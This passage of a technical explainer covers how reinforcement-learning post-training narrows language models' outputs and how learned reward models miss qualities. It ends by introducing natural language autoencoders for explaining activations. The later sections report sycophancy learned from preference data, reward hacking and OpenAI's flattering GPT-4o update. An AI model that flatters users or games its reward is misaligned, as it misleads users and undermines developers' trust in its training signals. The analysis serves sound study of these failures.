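| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The drift slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the advantage approaches zero, but the gap keeps widening.

Sampling makes this worse. If A and B started exactly even, the formula would keep them even, but a sampled group will usually contain more of one than the other. In a controlled experiment by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO amplified whichever correct answer chance had favoured, until it dominated. A correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, training reinforces different answers, which tends to make the rare one even less likely.

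The number of ways to reach an answer also affects how often the model gives it. In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, two goals had the same reward, with 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. The model reached both goals early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with 35 routes.

When rewards differ, even the best answer can become very unlikely during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case in which the starting model gives the second-best answer twice the probability of the best one, and all other answers earn nothing. Even with exact updates, the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer falls to roughly e^(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is the shortfall from the maximum reward that the developer will accept. Training then has to raise that probability again, which might never happen with real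 samples because the best answer might never be sampled.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the starting model π₀:

E[R] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange. The objective becomes

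β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity to treat the penalized objective as a way of matching a target distribution. The objective is no longer linear in the policy, so its best solution can be random. But the solution is only as varied as the target, and the target's variety depends on the ratio

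π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

When two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the penalty preserves the starting model's ratio between them whatever the value of β. For example, if they start at 9% and 1%, with wrong answers making up the other 90%, training with β = 0.1 raises them to about 90% and 10%, which is still 9 to 1.

If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.02, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1. If the rewards come from a learned score, a gap of 0.1 may be mostly noise, yet the lower-scoring answer almost vanishes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value the ratio is about 10⁴³ to 1.

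GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most of them settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, so a few must have settled on 2. The formula can't explain those few, because with equal rewards the best policy keeps the starting preference for 1. The outcome therefore reflects the training process as well as the objective.

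Dymetman offers another reason why a small β fails in practice. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the starting model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. But a real network may not be able to represent that policy exactly, so training has to select among approximations. In Dymetman's example, one candidate is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the ideal policy would. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The varied candidate scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064, and the repetitive one scores higher when β is lower.

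### Measuring the loss

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with a *branching factor*, the effective number of next tokens that a model is choosing among:

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. A model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step has B = 4. In tests that included the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the versions trained to follow instructions and human preferences had branching factors two to five times lower than the original models. At the start of an answer, the factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

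These models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss of variety came from reinforcement learning. The variety may also remain in the trained models. Giving an original model the first few words of a typical assistant's answer, such as "Sure", sharply narrowed what it wrote next. Yang and colleagues suspect that the later training mostly steers models onto narrow paths that already existed.

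For reasoning models, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, and after training it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern on a set of training problems. Pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still solved more problems than the trained model when both had enough attempts. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

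Pass@k is only indirect evidence about variety among correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct solution to a problem has a perfect pass@k on it. A fall in pass@k means that the model no longer solves some problems in any of its k attempts. Losing variety could still contribute to that fall, because if training drops one of two methods that work equally well on one problem, the dropped method may be the only one that works on another.

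Newer results show that the fall isn't universal. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write formal specifications for programs beat its starting model at every number of attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved and missed only one that the starting model solved. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the trained model needed at most 16 attempts to reliably solve hard problems that the starting model practically never solved in 1,024.

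*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that a model can gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. Some of the gains were later lost, so the total number of solvable problems could fall even though the model had learned something new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites work that attributes the losses to hard problems whose rare correct answers don't appear in small groups of samples.

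### Who needs variety, and who doesn't

A novelist who asks for ten plots gains little from ten versions of the same one. A chemist looking for new drugs needs many different molecules, because a promising candidate can fail in later tests. Both want broad coverage of the good answers, but neither needs those answers to appear in any particular proportions.

People who use language models to simulate surveys need the models to give each answer as often as real respondents do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a poll on increased education spending. About 54% of respondents called it a top priority, 34% an important but lesser one and 8% a lower priority, while 4% opposed it. A model that always answers "top priority" matches a randomly chosen respondent more often than any other policy would, but it makes the public look unanimous.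 Its total variation distance from the real answers is 0.46. Choosing the four options equally often adds variety but is nearly as far from the real answers, with a distance of 0.38.

Many users don't want variety. Someone who asks for a medicine's maximum dose wants the right number every time, and much of a starting model's variety consists of mistakes that training is supposed to remove. Yang and colleagues found that losing variety can also make reasoning more dependable. Models that reason at length before answering reach a later, more predictable stage of their output, so their answers vary less between attempts.

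Even among correct answers, more variety can mean lower quality. A checker that marks proofs right or wrong gives a clumsy proof the same reward as an elegant one, so a model that used both equally often would produce more clumsy proofs than one that favored elegant proofs. Sinha and colleagues warn that methods like theirs can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalize those answers enough.

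How much the loss of variety matters depends on how many attempts the user can make and check. A high pass@1 is more useful than a long list of alternatives if the user has only one attempt. When the user can make hundreds of attempts and has a reliable checker, as in a search for proofs or molecules, losing a rare but successful approach can be a serious setback.

### Spreading probability over the good answers

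The most direct repair rewards an even spread. Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, which maximizes

log J − τ KL(u‖q)

where q is the model's current mix of correct answers, u is an even mix and τ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, this gives larger updates to correct answers that the model rarely produces. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, one nine times as probable as the other. With τ = 0.5, the common answer gets 30% of the reinforcement and the rare one gets 70%.

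They compared UCPO with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the average share of problems solved.

| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | UCPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

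The smallest model lost two points when given one attempt, but the larger ones lost almost nothing. The biggest gains came on small tests such as AIME, where ten percentage points is three more problems. The equations in correct solutions to the same problem also differed more, which suggests that the model was not just rewording one method. However, UCPO balances individual texts, so a method that can be written in a thousand ways still counts a thousand times.

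The 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues reaches an even spread by changing the rewards. If an answer y is good enough, its new reward is

R(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

where z is the good answer that the starting model favours most. For the two answers that started at 9 to 1, the rarer one gets an extra β log 9. The penalized optimum multiplies its relative probability by exp(log 9) = 9, which makes the two equal. With this change, many runs of the "1 or 2" experiment learned to give both numbers about equally often. In a test on creative questions, a measure of distinct answers rose from 3.88 under a standard method to between 4.14 and 4.62, compared with 4.01 for the untrained model. A measure of differences in meaning stayed below the untrained model's level, so the repair was only partial.

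Simpler methods have clear weaknesses. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, puts some probability on every answer, including terrible ones. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, it barely changed the smallest model's success with 64 attempts. Rewarding pass@k directly raised that figure more, to 77.9%, but cut the model's success with one attempt to 35.1%. The pass@k reward doesn't favour variety among correct answers, and its benefit probably comes from pushing the model less on easy problems. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that once a model always solves a problem, this reward stops pushing it to change.

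### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers by dividing each reward by the current probability of its answer. An answer that appears twice as often gets half the reward each time, so popularity no longer helps it. In their simple model, the probabilities settle at

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ r

Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would end with probabilities of 53% and 47%, whereas the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.02 would give them about 99.3% and 0.7%.

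They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known list of valid answers. The share of valid answers that the model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules about DNA. That share measures variety much more directly than pass@k does.

Their drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, the method found 1,478 good molecules and the standard algorithm found one. But in 2025 experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, the same algorithm took about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules on a task of the same name. The baseline that found only one molecule may have been set up differently, or badly.

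Long texts and images rarely repeat exactly, so it is hard to count how often each answer occurs. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each answer's reward by the number of similar answers. In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, a policy trained with GRPO went to the same one every time. A policy trained with the new method went to each between 24% and 26% of the time. Its average reward was lower, 4.59 against 6.96, because it also visited the less rewarding areas around each destination.

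The main disadvantage of making probability proportional to reward is that many poor answers can together receive most of the probability. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred poor answers have 0.1 each, the good answer gets only about 9% of the probability. The method works best when poor answers have a reward of zero.

### Matching a target distribution

If developers know what mix of answers they want, they can train a model towards it. Jo trained a small Llama model on the real distribution of survey answers using the logarithmic loss. On new questions, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's output only reduced it to 0.17. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so the right spread in one task may not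 carry over to another.

No one has a survey of ideal solutions to reasoning problems, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a target from each group of sampled answers. Each answer's target probability is proportional to exp(reward/α), and the model is penalized for differing from the target. On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal benchmark. The target contains only answers the model sampled, so this method can protect an approach that appears in the group but can't bring back one that has disappeared.

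Researchers disagree about why ordinary training misses such targets. Li and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. KL(π‖target) heavily penalizes giving answers that the target excludes but only mildly penalizes omitting good ones, and swapping the arguments reverses this. GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) reply that a flexible enough model can match the target in either direction, so the problem is usually that the target itself has little variety. Dymetman's example supports both views, because the direction matters only when the model can't represent the target exactly.

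### Training against uncertain rewards

Variety may also help a model because nobody knows exactly what the user wants. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward function with several possible ones. The model gives n answers, and its score is the reward of the best answer under each function, averaged over the functions.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants A and a 30% chance that the user wants B. If the model gives A with probability q and gets two attempts, its expected score is

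0.7[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3[1 − q²]

The score is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.79, compared with 0.70 for always answering A. With one attempt, the best policy is again to always answer A, as with the coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With two attempts and a single reward that accepts both answers, every mix scores 1. A mix is therefore the best policy only when there are several attempts and the reward is uncertain.

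The best mix also depends on the number of attempts. With three attempts, the best q is about 0.60. If all possible wishes are equally likely, an even spread is best for any number of attempts above one. The developer has to supply the possible rewards and their probabilities, and a poor guess about what users want will produce the wrong mix.

The table applies each approach to two good answers that start with equal probability and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

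| Objective | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward alone | 100% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Target proportional to exp(reward/0.1) | 73% | 27% |
| Reward divided by probability | 53% | 47% |
| Even spread over good answers | 50% | 50% |
| Uncertain reward, 60% chance that the user wants the first, two attempts | 60% | 40% |

### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

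The same limit applies to tasks with many steps if each step earns a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action. In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals can't be expressed by such a reward.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn the same way in both rooms but doesn't care which way. Let V(LR) be the total reward for turning left and then right, and so on. Each total is the reward in the first room plus the reward in the second, so

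V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

Both sides contain the same four rewards, so the two policies the owner accepts can't both score higher than the two the owner rejects. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that, for a given environment and goal, constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate extended the list in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. A single Markov reward generally can't express the goal of maximizing the smaller of two scores, or accepting a lower average return to avoid a small chance of disaster. It also generally can't express requirements about what the robot *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

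A reward can express some of these goals if the robot has a memory. If its description of the second room includes which way it turned in the first, a reward for turning the same way again is easy to write. Memory doesn't help with variety across separate attempts, because the model's input for each attempt doesn't include its answers from the others.

An objective that is nonlinear in the policy can reward variety. One example is the entropy of how often a robot visits each place, which is highest when its visits are evenly spread. Nonlinear functions of averages are often hard to optimize from a few samples, because applying the function to a noisy average usually gives a biased estimate. The method for uncertain rewards avoids this bias by scoring small sets of answers and averaging the scores.

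Developers can also have the model write the whole collection in one output. If it writes ten story ideas in a single reply, an ordinary reward can measure how much they differ. But two people who make the same request might still get the same ten ideas.

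## Rewards learned from human preferences: qualities that are left out

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether advice is wise or a letter is tactful. For such tasks, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

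A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be a poor guide to what they want. The people may have overlooked a quality that matters, or had no way to judge it. They may also have wanted different things, which a single score per answer can't represent.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

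P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change this loss, which depends only on the gaps between scores. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 1, and if they split evenly it is 0.

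The reward model's logarithmic loss is lowest when its predicted frequencies match those of people's actual choices, including their mistakes. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, because they can't tell which is right. A perfectly fitted reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. More comparisons from the same people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

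*Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, can arise in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that if people favour answers that match their own assumptions, reward models can learn to reward agreement. Sycophancy often increases after training on preferences and tends to be greater in larger models.

### Moving effort to the measured quality

Suppose a model splits one unit of effort between polishing an answer's writing, a, and checking its facts, b. The true value of the answer is ln a + ln b, but the people comparing answers judge only the writing, so the reward is ln a.

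| Effort on writing | Reward, ln a | True value, ln a + ln b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The reward and the true value both rise as the share not spent on fact-checking grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Raising that share from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the reward by 0.68 but lowers the true value by 3.23. Beyond 0.99, the reward can barely increase, while each tenfold cut in fact-checking lowers the true value by another 2.3, without limit.

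The loss of true value is sometimes limited. If the true value were √a + √b, moving all the effort to writing would lower it only from 1.41 to 1, because the contribution of fact-checking can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that the loss can exceed any limit requires that an omitted quality can fall far enough and, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. The logarithmic example meets both conditions, because ln b has no lower limit as b approaches zero.

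The economic source of this argument is Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of pay. They also concluded that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a fixed wage may work better than a bonus tied to that part.

### Predicting which qualities will suffer

Wang and Huang try to predict the damage before training. They divide each quality's weight in their model by its true value w to get a *distortion index*

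D = λr/w + (1 − λ)

where, as before, r is the reward rate and λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. Omitted qualities have the lowest index, 1 − λ. Wang and Huang state that, when effort is equally productive for every quality, a rewarded quality gets too much effort if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1.

A simple case contradicts that rule. Suppose two qualities each have w = 1, λ is 0.5, and the reward covers only the first, with r = 0.5. The first quality's index is 0.75, so under the rule it should get too little effort. But the second's index is 0.5, and with square-root returns the first gets 69% of the effort, compared with an ideal of 50%. The effort a quality gets depends on how its index compares with the others. The more basic prediction, that omitted qualities lose effort, does follow from their proof.

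Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a testing budget that grows in line with the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. This count of qualities doesn't reflect how much each one matters. They also reject using one overall score to cover everything, since a single number provides only one dimension of feedback. But a single score equal to the true value would produce the ideal split of effort, so the number of scores matters less than what they depend on.

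In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) built a version of the index into software for examining reward models and proposed a direct test, but had not yet run it. A developer would leave one quality out of the evaluation, calculate the index, train a language model on the reward, and see whether that quality gets worse.

Estimating r may also be hard. Nadaf ranked the importance of 64 components in each of two reward models, first by their direct contribution to the score and then by the effect of swapping their activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, although each average came from just three pairs of answers. The evidence on sycophancy also conflicted, because one model, Skywork, gave sycophantic answers lower scores in two test pairs, but pushing its internal activity in a direction associated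 with agreement raised the score.

### How errors in the score grow during training

With the usual KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(R/β). If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error e, the resulting policy is proportional to

(best policy under the true reward) × exp(e/β)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to derive an exact formula for the true reward lost. Suppose a model initially gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the flattering one, but the reward model scores them 1 and 1.2.

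| Strength of penalty, β | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 1.17 | 0.14 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured a similar divergence in 2023, using a second reward model to represent people's true preferences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the damage grows as the error gets larger and the penalty gets weaker, but that isn't true of every error. The most dangerous errors are those that change which answer scores highest. If the reward model scored the flattering answer at 0.9, the error would still be large, but the honest answer would keep the higher score, and a very weak penalty would lead the model to give the honest answer almost every time.

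When a task has many steps, even a small error in the learned reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts from the fact that people often choose something for what it leads to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, a reward model may score vegetables as if she liked their taste. The paper proves that if people compare single steps with the long-term consequences in mind, standard fitting recovers the long-term value of each situation instead of its immediate reward.

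In one version of their three-situation example, a system waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, takes an unpleasant step worth −1, reaches a goal worth 20, and then has to wait again. It earns an average of 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the unpleasant step is +1, because people chose it as the way to the goal, then staying at that step forever scores 1 per step, while pursuing the goal averages only 0.21. The system therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

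### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update changed how feedback, memory and recent data were used, and each change had looked helpful on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

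OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

The live comparisons had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both recorded whether people liked the answers at the time. A flattering answer can do well on both and still lead someone into a bad decision a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company did not publish the weights of its reward signals, so outsiders can't check how much the new reward contributed.

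### What pooled comparisons hide

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. Differences among users would be a problem even if everyone judged their own interests perfectly.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person with utility function u prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where k measures how sharply choices follow utility. RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, as if they all came from one person.

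Suppose k = 5. For 20% of people, answer A has a utility of 1 and B has none. For the other 80%, B has a utility of 0.1 and A has none. The first group chooses A 99.3% of the time, and the second chooses B 62.2% of the time. Overall, A wins 50.1% of comparisons, so the two answers look about equally good. But A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for B.

The comparisons understate how strongly the first group prefers A. Its preference is ten times as strong as the other group's, but it moves the choice only about four times as far from 50%, because a probability can't go above 100%. If the first group were slightly smaller, at 19%, people would choose B in slightly more than half of the comparisons. RLHF with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point would then always give B, which provides less than half the average utility of A.

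Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. It measures lost welfare, and a value of 1 means none is lost. The term is unrelated to image distortion or to Wang and Huang's index.

They prove that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

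when there are many possible answers. The proof extends the two-group example. A small group cares strongly about one answer, everyone else cares slightly about all the others, and the group sizes make every comparison come out 50/50. The data then contain no clue to which answer the small group wants, however many people take part. For k = 5, the limit is 2.53, and the two-answer example already has a ratio of 2.5.

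If people always pick the answer they like better, a mild preference and a strong one produce the same choices. Noisier choices can reveal more about how strongly people feel, because the limit approaches 1 as k approaches zero.

### Nash learning and its guarantee

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time, rather than fitting a score to each answer. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by equal margins, the solution gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

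Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. They first bound the win rate with a straight-line formula:

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ k(L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y))

U is average utility, L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(k) − ½)/k is its average slope between 0 and k. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero when x is the Nash policy and y is the best policy. U(best)/U(Nash) is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the limit above.

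| k | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF with no limit on movement, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The RLHF figures are upper bounds, and for large k the worst known cases reach only about k. The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't mean it finds the best answer. In the two-group example with a 19% minority, it too would always give B.

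RLHF can do much worse when developers limit how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose again that k = 5, and that 97% of people have utilities of 0.2 for answer X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z, while the other 3% have a utility of 1 for Y and 0 for the others. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, which Y beats 3.6% of the time and X beats 3.2% of the time, so Y gets a higher score than X. If the starting model practically never gives Z, the limit leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF picks Y. Its average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for X. People would choose X over Y 71% of the time in a direct comparison, and Nash learning uses that win rate.

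Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. The same results apply to direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model. Public rankings of language models can also have this kind of error. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, so its top model may be less useful on average than one ranked below it.

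A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. In the example, people mostly judged Z, which the model almost never produces. Without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare the model's own typical answers.

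### Different answers for different groups

No single answer can satisfy both groups in the first example. If the system had information on which group each user belonged to, it could give A to the 20% and B to the 80%. Average utility would then be 0.28, which is higher than if it always gave A.

Training a separate policy for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But one person can be a nurse, a parent and a beginner at programming, and 20 overlapping groups can form about a million combinations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that trains one policy for all the groups and approaches the limit of Gölz and colleagues within each group as data accumulate. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need more data. When nearly everyone in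 a group shares a favourite answer that the model may give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended answers, and the method requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

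None of these methods addresses the first problem, because they all treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. If a group enjoys flattery, a model trained to serve that group better will flatter it more.

### Adding measures and combining reward models

Adding even a weak measure of an omitted quality to the reward can prevent most of the damage. In the effort example, suppose the reward becomes ln a + 0.1 ln b. The policy that maximizes this reward puts 91% of its effort into writing, and the true value is −2.49 instead of falling without limit. With a weight of 0.5, the true value is −1.50, close to the ideal −1.39.

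Adding a measure helps only if it tracks the missing quality. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was an additional measure, but it gave more weight to pleasing the user. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing people a simulated outcome before asking for their ratings. A shopper, for example, would rate a recommendation after learning whether the product worked, rather than right after a persuasive sales pitch. Models trained this way served users' actual interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts real outcomes.

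Another repair is to use a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward after training approaches the ideal as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n reward models. Nine models would have about a third of the shortfall of one. The proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover biases the models share. If every reward model learned from people who like flattery, for example, they will all overrate it, and averaging their scores won't remove the error. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

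A more cautious version uses the lower end of the ensemble's scores, which discourages answers that the reward models score differently. It doesn't help when the models all give the same wrong score.

Ensembles therefore work best on errors caused by limited data or chance differences between training runs. They do little to capture a quality that nobody judged, and they can't recover how strong people's preferences are if the comparisons didn't record it.

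### Stopping early and checking again

In the effort example, a developer who stopped training at an even split would get the best possible result. But the developer can't tell from the reward when to stop, because the reward keeps rising past that point. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the damage from a bad reward, but it also reduces the benefit from a good one, and the developer also has to set its strength without seeing the true value.

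The choice of optimization method can help a little. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how much different methods raised the reward model's score with how far they moved from the starting model, on summarization and safety tasks. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the theoretical best at every distance, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. A developer could use the first approach to reach the same score with a smaller change in behaviour. But these experiments measured the reward model's score, not whether people were better off.

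To know when to stop, developers need new judgments of the current model's answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how such checks could work in theory. At regular intervals, a person identifies the qualities where a little more effort would add the most value and rewards them until the next check. If the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between checks, each round improves the true value. In the effort example, the person would reward writing until the split was even and then stop. If the person instead rewards both the qualities where a little more effort would add the most value and those where it would add the least, and the system can hold everything else constant, the process converges to the best outcome.

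This requires the person to notice every quality that matters, which the original comparisons did not ensure. New checks are more informative when they use different evidence, such as specialists' judgments, outcomes weeks later, or tests for a specific fault like sycophancy. They also have to be able to change the release decision. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong before the April release, and the company later said it would block future launches over such concerns even when the live comparisons looked good.

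## Explanations of a model's activations scored by reconstruction

A language model's *activations* are the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and writing the next token. People can't tell what these numbers mean by reading them, so a developer who wants plain-English explanations of them has no correct examples to train on.

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes a way to train a model to explain activations without reference explanations. The model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from those words alone. An explanation counts as good if the rebuilt activation is accurate. This test compares two lists of numbers, so it doesn't check whether the explanation is true.

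### From numbers to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the pair of models a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). It works in four steps:

1. The model under study, called the target, reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
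2. The *verbalizer*, a modified copy of the target, receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of only the target's earlier layers, reads the description and outputs an estimate ĥ. It has no access to h or to the original text.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The target itself doesn't change.

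The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the squared error is lower.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

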